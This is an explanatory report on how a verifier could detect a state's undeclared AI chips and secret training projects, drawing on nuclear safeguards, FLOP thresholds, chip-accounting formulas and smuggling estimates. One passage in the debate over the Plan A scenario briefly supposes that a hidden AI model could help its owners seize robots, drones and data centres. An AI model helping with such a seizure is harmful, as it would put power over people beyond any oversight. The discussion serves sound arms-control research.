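# Verifying that a state has no secret AI training project

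## What the verifier is asked to establish

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement it has signed. Diplomats and engineers developed it mainly for nuclear weapons, and in the past few years researchers have tried to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). If states agree to limit the training of the largest AI systems, each will want good reason to believe that the others are not continuing in secret. A verifier, which may be another state or an international body, does the checking. The state being checked, called the inspected state, might be the United States or China, and a prudent verifier assumes that either is capable and may try to deceive. The verifier is concerned about a secret project, which is a state-backed effort that exceeds the agreed limit and runs on AI chips the state never reported.

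### Why the search is for chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. The computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the model to answer requests once the weights are fixed. The two now overlap, because in the later stages of training the computer has the model produce many answers, then adjusts the weights according to how good those answers were.

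Both kinds of work consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. AI chips are processors specialised for doing this arithmetic in bulk. Analysts commonly add up chips of different kinds in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak, and a real training job might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single chip nearly 8,000 years, while about 32,000 chips would finish it in three months. A developer who wants the result while it is still useful therefore has to assemble thousands of chips, supply them with power and cooling, and link them so that they can work on one model together.

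The verifier can look for the chips used to train AI. A finished model fits on a few storage drives, code can be copied in seconds, and a person can carry a training method in their head. Chips can't be copied, and they have to be made in one of a small number of advanced factories, shipped, and housed in a building with a large electricity supply. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI verification, calls the monitoring of computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure. "Moderately" seems right, because a person can carry a single chip by hand, and the same chip can serve customers one week and train a model the next.

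### Declared and undeclared chips

Under most proposals the inspected state would begin by declaring its chips, where they are and what they are doing. The verifier then has two quite different things to find out. One is whether the declared chips are doing what the state says. The other is whether the state has chips it did not declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide each of these again, which gives four tasks:

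- verify that the declared models and their outputs came about in the way the developer claims;
- verify that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, for instance certain results on safety tests;
- verify that all the work done in known AI data centres is accounted for;
- verify that nobody has hidden AI data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

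A secret project on undeclared chips is a breach of the fourth kind, and a state could commit it while passing the other three checks. Baker and colleagues limit all four to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for several months. This definition excludes a university laboratory, but the parties still have to decide exactly how large a project must be before it matters.

Some tools for these tasks are better than others. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that record power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A network tap or power meter covers only the machines it is fitted to, so the verifier has to rely more on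 the human sources to detect hidden chips. Baker and colleagues think these sources could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation and would be useful for every task, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source research only as supplements, less robust than any of the six layers.

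Self-reporting cannot fill the gap. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by advisers for the United Nations, notes that reporting duties in the European Union, the United States and China do not reduce the need for outside verification. This is almost self-evident for undeclared chips, since a state that is hiding a data centre will not report it.

### A correct declaration and a complete one

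Nuclear inspectors have made the same distinction for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons, a state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether the declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true. For example, the uranium listed at a plant must be there in the stated amount. A declaration is complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring, but they have no such list to work from when they test completeness.

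The agency's standard arrangement, the Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, dates from the early 1970s and was designed around declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well this and other nuclear verification systems had worked. The safeguards did very well at declared sites, and no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded facility. But they repeatedly failed to alert the agency to activity elsewhere, including secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while such agreements were in force. The agency also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases abroad by South Korea. None of these programmes produced a bomb before it was discovered or abandoned, but Iraq came close.

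These findings suggest that states intent on cheating did so in places inspectors did not inspect. An AI verifier should expect the same, since better monitoring of declared chips gives a determined violator more reason to use undeclared ones.

There were partial exceptions. In North Korea, the first inspections of what the state had declared showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Several years after Israel bombed and destroyed a building in Syria, the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

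The near miss in Iraq led governments to strengthen the system. From the late 1990s, many states added an Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements, which requires them to report more kinds of activity and gives inspectors access, with some qualifications, to places outside declared nuclear facilities. Baker finds no known major failure of the combined system. He also finds none in the strongest arrangements under two other kinds of treaty: the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow that included extensive inspections, and the worldwide network of some 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear tests.

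Baker's method limits what his count can show. He looked for violations that a system had missed and that later became known, so the count leaves out any that have never come to light. His main sources were reports by the IAEA and by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. For the Additional Protocols, he compared political scientist Philipp Bleek's dataset of when states pursued nuclear weapons with the dates on which those states accepted a protocol. There were also very few attempts to catch. After a single attempt, a system that catches only half of all violators would still have a perfect record half the time. Baker calls the protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. The one known case is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

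The missile treaties and test bans carry over to AI less well than their records suggest. Inspectors under the missile treaties visited only declared sites, and the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones. Baker counts a single accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive inspections, which the United States made against Russia 26 years after the treaty took effect. He tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate in that case, but grants that the timing is ambiguous. Distant instruments can detect an underground nuclear test because it shakes the ground, whereas a training run sends out no such signal. The failures of the old safeguards are the firmer finding, because several states exploited the same gap.

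### What a verifier can have instead of proof

No amount of searching proves that a secret project does not exist, because a search would also find nothing if the state had hidden the project well. To be certain, the verifier would have to look everywhere in a large country at once, and keep looking. The IAEA's reports reflect this. When a state has only the older safeguards agreement, the agency does not report that it has no undeclared facilities. Even among the 132 states that also had an Additional Protocol in force in 2021, the agency said its evaluation of 60 was still going on. Baker found that the proportion was much the same before the pandemic.

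The verifier can aim for a more limited conclusion, that if a project above a certain size had existed, the methods in use would have had a certain probability of revealing it in time to act. For example, using invented figures, a verifier might conclude that a project using 50,000 H100-equivalents would have had a 90 percent chance of being discovered within six months. The conclusion needs a size threshold because smaller projects are easier to hide. It needs a time limit because discovery after training has finished comes too late to prevent much, since the state already has the model and can copy it. The 90 percent is the detection probability, the chance that the methods would reveal a project if there were one. It is not the probability that the state is honest, which also depends on how likely cheating was in the first place.

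The verifier does not always need to find the project. Baker and colleagues point out that a state in breach may refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

How high the detection probability should be is a political question. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. Both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, not expert calculations. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that would have needed intrusive inspection. Daley expects AI to be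 harder. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, and any remaining doubt gives domestic opponents grounds to demand more access.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

Researchers had already argued for some time that the technical side of verification was manageable. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work, as amodo recounts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. By mid-September there was a proposal for a slowdown, along with new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. These developments prompted the Atlantic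 Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

The two governments have agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue covers exchanging methods for testing models before release. It contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

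Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it always under human control. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the next day that both men had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026) remarks in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. None of the announced terms limits training or requires either country to declare its chips or allow inspections.

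In the same week, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For now, then, American policy relies on denying China chips, whereas an agreement of the kind described above would require each country to show the other what it has.

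Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what the two countries might verify together. They see verification as a way to widen cooperation on risks that cross borders. They examine how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims" and describe three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They conclude that these mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and more discussion with public authorities and industry.

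## Decide how large a secret project would have to be to matter

Before the verifier counts any chips, the parties have to put numbers on the size threshold and the time limit. Nuclear inspectors have worked with such a pair of numbers for decades. The safeguards agreements of the 1970s commit the IAEA to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, and the agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time limit depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The traditional goal is to detect diversion within a month for separated plutonium and within a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

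The deadline also has to leave room for a response. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, sets out a condition that amounts to this:

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs

Gan considers a country six months behind the leader that secretly resumes its whole national programme while the leader makes no progress. If the country started on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it started at month 12 and only 5.7 if it started at month 24, because its stock of chips would have kept growing. A one-year deadline for detection would therefore suit the start of the pause but soon become too long. If the cheating began at month 12, a verifier that took ten months to detect it would meet the deadline but still be too late. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and a project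 limited to chips hidden at the outset would gain nothing from new production. Still, an AI verifier probably can't use the same deadline throughout a pause.

The parties also need to say what they fear. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, which has stopped development. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. Whether the breach mattered depends on whether a temporary lead is itself dangerous.

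### From chips to FLOP

Most proposals that set a limit express it as the total FLOP of a training run. A verifier searching for an undeclared project can't observe that number, but it can look for chips, and a short formula connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. At the 40 percent assumed earlier, an H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table shows how long groups of H100s would take to complete training runs of different sizes.

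| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 290 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

In 100 days, 100,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and around 4 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run they knew of in mid-2025.

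The formula doesn't specify numerical precision or account for the work done before the final training run. Berg and Ho double their figure for chip speed because they assume developers will train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so a treaty that limits FLOP has to specify the precision. Developers also carry out smaller experiments and trial runs before they scale up a model, and a secret project would need chips for those too.

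Because chips and time trade off, the quantity and the deadline have to be chosen together. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in 29 days, one with 16,000 in six months, and one with 1,600 in five years. The verifier would have to find the largest site within weeks, though that site is also the easiest to notice. It would have years to find the smallest, provided its methods can detect a site that small.

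### A limit of sixteen chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify a size above which training would be forbidden, and those limits vary by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The lowest threshold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,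 outside a monitored site.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for setting the limit so low. First, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that turned out too high could be catastrophic, so they prefer to err on the low side. Second, 10^24 FLOP is already enough to train a capable model. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they expect later models to do more with the same amount of computation.

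The 16-chip rule works well for the upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, because 16 chips would need five years to reach it. But they could pass the lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, in 18 days, so the rule alone can't ensure that someone monitors every run that needs it. Finding violations is the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers cannot rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence if a state is actively concealing them. A site with 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. MIRI's number may be the right judgment about danger, but it is far below what a verifier could promise to detect.

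### A tolerance of half a million

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, asks whether the world could tolerate what a verifier would probably miss. Its *Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, the two governments reach agreement in 2029, move AI work into data centres that each can audit, and let legal AI keep improving under a shared ceiling. They pause this improvement in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

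In one branch of the scenario, China cheats with about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. By the formula above, that many chips would pass MIRI's limit in under an hour and a half. The AI Futures Project still considers the project slow, because the hidden chips are a quarter of one percent of the about 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario's world at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that total is doing AI research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, also report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects.

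Developers need chips for the final training run and for the thousands of experiments they use to learn how to build the next model. With fewer chips, a team tries fewer ideas. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that when AI systems are speeding up AI research, a tenfold cut in computing power makes progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

In the scenario, the verifier seems to have more than a decade to find a hidden project before it reaches superintelligence. A reply in the team's voice, posted under the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), says that such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the sixfold slowdown for each tenfold cut holds over that larger gap, the project would move about 14 times more slowly. A reader of the scenario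 asked why the project seems to reach superintelligence only around 2044, when the deal takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. At a fourteenth of the speed, that year of work would take 14 years. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the time to a decisive breakthrough at "somewhere north of a decade" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

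In the same reply, the team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040. This estimate accounts for both the project's slow pace and the chance that it would be caught. The team thinks the deal itself is much more likely to collapse or badly degrade by then, with a chance of about 50 percent.

### How firm is the decade?

The date depends heavily on the slowdown factor, so the next table repeats the calculation with other slowdown factors, keeping the thirtyfold gap and the one year of remaining work.

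| Assumption | Slowdown with 10 times less compute | Slowdown with 30 times less | Hidden project finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, high end | 8 | 22 | 2051 |
| AI Futures Project, best guess | 6 | 14 | 2044 |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 3.5 | 6 | 2036 |
| Gan | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2035 |

Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed. Both this assumption and the sixfold figure are modelling judgments. No one has cut a leading laboratory's chips by nine-tenths to measure the effect. Two defensible guesses therefore give finish dates nine years apart, one of them well before the deal is due to end.

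The size of the hidden stock matters nearly as much. Alexander uses a figure of 1.5 percent of the world's computing power, six times the share in the scenario's cheating branch. If the state hid only three times as many chips as the calculation assumes, the gap would shrink from thirtyfold to tenfold, and the best guess for the delay would fall from fourteen years to six. The delay also scales with the estimate of remaining work. If the pause had begun when superintelligence was two years off instead of one, every delay in the table would double, which is a good argument for an early agreement.

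Chips wear out, which helps the verifier. A critic of the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that can't obtain replacements would have a shrinking stock of chips long before 2044. The critic offered no data, though, and a state could run its chips more gently or keep spares.

On balance the decade looks like a reasonable central guess with a very wide margin. A cautious verifier would plan for about five years.

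### What makes a smaller project dangerous

The number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium needed to make a bomb, for which eight kilograms is always enough. The main cause is better algorithms, which reach the same level of performance with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known measurement in 2024. They found that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years, with a range of three to eight years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then train in a month a model that now takes 100,000 H100s a month.

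That measurement is already old for a field that moves this fast. The present rate is uncertain, and the AI Futures Project gives this uncertainty as the main reason its slowdown interval is so wide. An agreement would also change the rate. If new algorithms come mostly from large experiments, restricting those experiments would slow algorithmic progress, but the AI Futures Project lists the size of that effect among its open questions. Better chips let the same amount of computation fit into a smaller building, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, though they don't reduce the FLOP a model needs. A threshold in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips automatically, unlike one that counts boxes.

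A state can also avoid most of the training by stealing the weights of a finished model that took somebody else 10^26 FLOP to train. It then needs only enough chips to run the model or train it a little further. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on additional training of an existing model, which sixteen H100s would reach in six months. Plan A relies on keeping weights inside guarded data centres. Alexander describes network connections so slow that sending a model out would take decades, and searches of everyone who enters or leaves. In the scenario, both governments soon trust these defences and resume building larger models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the date could slip without harming the plan, but that the two sides must eventually agree on whether theft is possible. If they can't, they may have to assume that a hidden project could steal every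 improved legal model.

A developer can copy some of a strong model's ability without a break-in by asking it a large number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This method, called distillation, takes much less computation than developing the same ability independently. Plan A's defence is to monitor how people use legal models, so that a customer who collects answers in bulk, or uses an expert-level model to do AI research, would attract attention. It is unknown how much ability a patient state could gather without attracting attention, and the AI Futures Project asks for better ways to bound this amount.

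Published research is the most awkward of these leaks because Plan A deliberately creates it. The scenario calls for "total research transparency". The blog Planned Obsolescence explains that everyone could see anything one AI researcher can see, such as training code, model designs or experimental results, while the weights would stay secret. This makes it much easier to check what legal laboratories are doing, but it also gives their discoveries to any hidden project. The AI Futures Project expects companies to spend less on algorithms they must give away, so legal progress would come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also like to encourage methods that work only at very large scale. According to one commenter, a member of the team has since accepted in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, not from transparency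 alone.

MIRI's draft does the opposite and restricts the research itself. The verifier then has to look for secret research too, since a state could break the agreement with a small group of people and hardly any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits and groups those for detecting covert projects separately. Secrecy also has a weakness, which came up in the discussion of Plan A. If American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories and one of them learns of a far more efficient algorithm, both governments have it, and either could run it on a small hidden stock of chips without the other knowing.

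### Is a hidden project worse during a halt?

Whether half a million hidden chips are tolerable depends partly on whether legal AI keeps advancing. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because legal models would stay ahead of it. Under a complete halt, legal models would stop improving. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world still used the models of 2030. The author added that the answer wasn't obvious either way.

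The critic who had raised the point about chip failures thought the halt was safer, especially if governments also dismantled the factories that make advanced chips. The critic argued that few states would dare to cheat in a world that had gone so far, and that spies would more likely than not expose one that did. A hidden model would also need robots, factories and far more chips to turn its intelligence into power, and a sudden build-up would be conspicuous in a world without them. Plan A's world would already have all of these in large numbers, so a hidden model that got ahead could help its owners seize robots, drones and a few percent of the enormous legal data centres.

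Another participant doubted that fear would stop governments from cheating, because states that think AI is very dangerous will agree on a lower ceiling, and each can still gain by going slightly above it. Someone else expected verification to get easier during a long halt, as hidden chips wore out, officials changed their minds and intelligence agencies kept investigating.

The two sides are mostly addressing different risks. Continued legal progress makes it less likely that a hidden project will pull ahead, and a halt limits what the project could do if it did. The choice also affects how the verifier should write the threshold. Under a halt, the threshold should be an absolute number of chips, which has to fall as algorithms improve. Under Plan A, it should be closer to a fraction of what the legal projects have, and it can be large for as long as they keep advancing. But the legal projects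 stop in 2035 for five years, and the hidden project would finish that same year on Gan's assumption about the pace of research.

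## Estimate how many chips the state should have

Once the parties have agreed on a threshold, the verifier has to find out whether that many chips could be missing. In chip accounting, it compares the chips a state should have, according to records of production and trade, with the chips the state can show. The first figure is a sum:

expected stock = opening stock + domestic production + legal imports + illegal imports − exports − scrap and failures

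The opening stock is the number of chips the state held on the day the accounts begin. The verifier subtracts the chips it has counted from the expected stock. Nuclear inspectors do the same for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Every term in the calculation contains some error, so a difference does not prove cheating, as the case of Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons showed. A state could also hide chips without creating a difference, because chips that entered the country without a record are missing from both the expected stock and the count.

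This calculation has already been done on a smaller scale for one company, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those may have gone to China, but the difference between the two counts doesn't show where they went, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China.

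### The records and who holds them

| Term | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Past sales, company accounts, data-centre inventories | Chip designers, server makers, owners |
| Domestic production | Wafer output, yields, memory and packaging supply | Foundries, memory makers, packaging firms |
| Legal imports | Sales ledgers, export licences, customs declarations | Chip designers, distributors, licensing offices, customs on both sides |
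| Illegal imports | Court cases, customs figures that disagree, black-market prices and volumes | Prosecutors, customs, journalists, intelligence agencies |
| Exports | Sales ledgers and customs declarations | Sellers, customs on both sides |
| Scrap and failures | Warranty returns, maintenance logs, recycling receipts | Owners, manufacturers, recyclers |

The production term needs the most explanation. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and tests them. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to stacks of very fast memory.

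working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a foundry processes 100,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each (these figures are invented). At a yield of 40 percent it gets 2.4 million working dies, and at 50 percent it gets 3 million. A verifier who knew the exact number of wafers, but only that the yield was between 40 and 50 percent, would still be unsure about 600,000 dies. The factory's operators know the yield, and a state that wanted to hide chips could understate it.

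Inspectors can check the estimate against the state's memory supply, without knowing the yield. An H100 carries five working memory stacks, so a producer with 5 million stacks can finish at most a million H100s. Packaging capacity also limits how many chips a producer can finish. If a state falsified its wafer records, it would also have to falsify the memory and packaging records to match, and companies in other countries may hold some of those.

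These checks are practical because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. If the United States were the inspected state, its chips would mostly be counted as imports, because American companies design chips but have most of them made in Taiwan. A Chinese verifier would therefore want TSMC's records. Taipei might refuse to open them to Beijing, a political problem that better accounting can't solve.

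A chip designer's sales ledger may cover only the first sale of each chip. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers (Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, he gave no figure.

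### China's own production

Outsiders can see much less of what China makes for itself, though the amount is small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute the gap to Huawei making weaker chips and fewer of them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory, which suggests that a verifier should count memory stacks as carefully as wafers.

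Within China, though, domestic chips may be half of the total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip China had obtained, puts domestic production at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, and at least nine smaller suppliers account for the rest. The figures come largely from company reports and Epoch AI's data. The range is wide partly because unit counts are uncertain and partly because outsiders are unsure how many H100s a Huawei chip equals. ChinaTalk leaves out the smallest makers, which publish no specifications.

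Some chips sold by Chinese companies were also made abroad. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A verifier would miss these chips by counting only what Chinese foundries produce, and would count them twice by adding TSMC's suspicious shipments to Huawei's sales.

A count of production also does not show where the chips went. Epoch AI (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI chips, but it assigns all of Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. That is enough for a national total, but it doesn't tell a verifier which owners to visit. All this information also comes from companies that now publish it to impress investors, and a government preparing to cheat could tell them to stop. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors access to the foundries and packaging plants.

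### How many chips there are

In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. ChinaTalk cites a later Epoch AI figure of 20 million. Both are probably somewhat low, because Epoch AI counts only five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, relying mostly on the company's earnings commentary, then divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. A verifier with access to Nvidia's sales ledgers would not need to estimate the revenue split or the prices.

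Any such total goes out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, those rates would bring it to between 55 and 65 million by the end of 2026.

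ChinaTalk's estimate for China has four parts, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of chips | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these are in China. The rented chips are in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, and a verifier would have to count them in those countries' totals. If the host country has not joined the agreement, they may go uncounted.

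Two checks support the total. A colleague at ChinaTalk independently estimated how many chips China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article then pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP). If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it is only 800,000. A state could therefore halve or double the capacity it declares, without lying, by not stating the precision.

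Newer figures are harder to use. The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 572,000 from Huawei, according to an investment firm's summary of a Reuters report (AdValorem, *1‑Quarter Shift*, 2026). Many of these chips are much weaker than an H100, so the count can't simply be added to ChinaTalk's total. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, by the journalist Craig Crawford (2026), cites another Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this stockpile would equal a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole mainland. The seller has already recorded these chips as sold, but the mainland has not yet recorded them as imports, so the accounts need a common date and a rule for goods in transit.

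### Smuggling as a test of the count

Estimates of chip smuggling into China suggest how uncertain this kind of count can be. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors and journalists have looked hard for violations. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

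Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. The result depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Without the other adjustments, the total would be about 350,000 if 80 percent were detected and 2.8 million if 10 percent were. With them, the median estimate is 530,000.

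The second estimate starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000 in normal periods). It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own supply, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. The two medians are close, but the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

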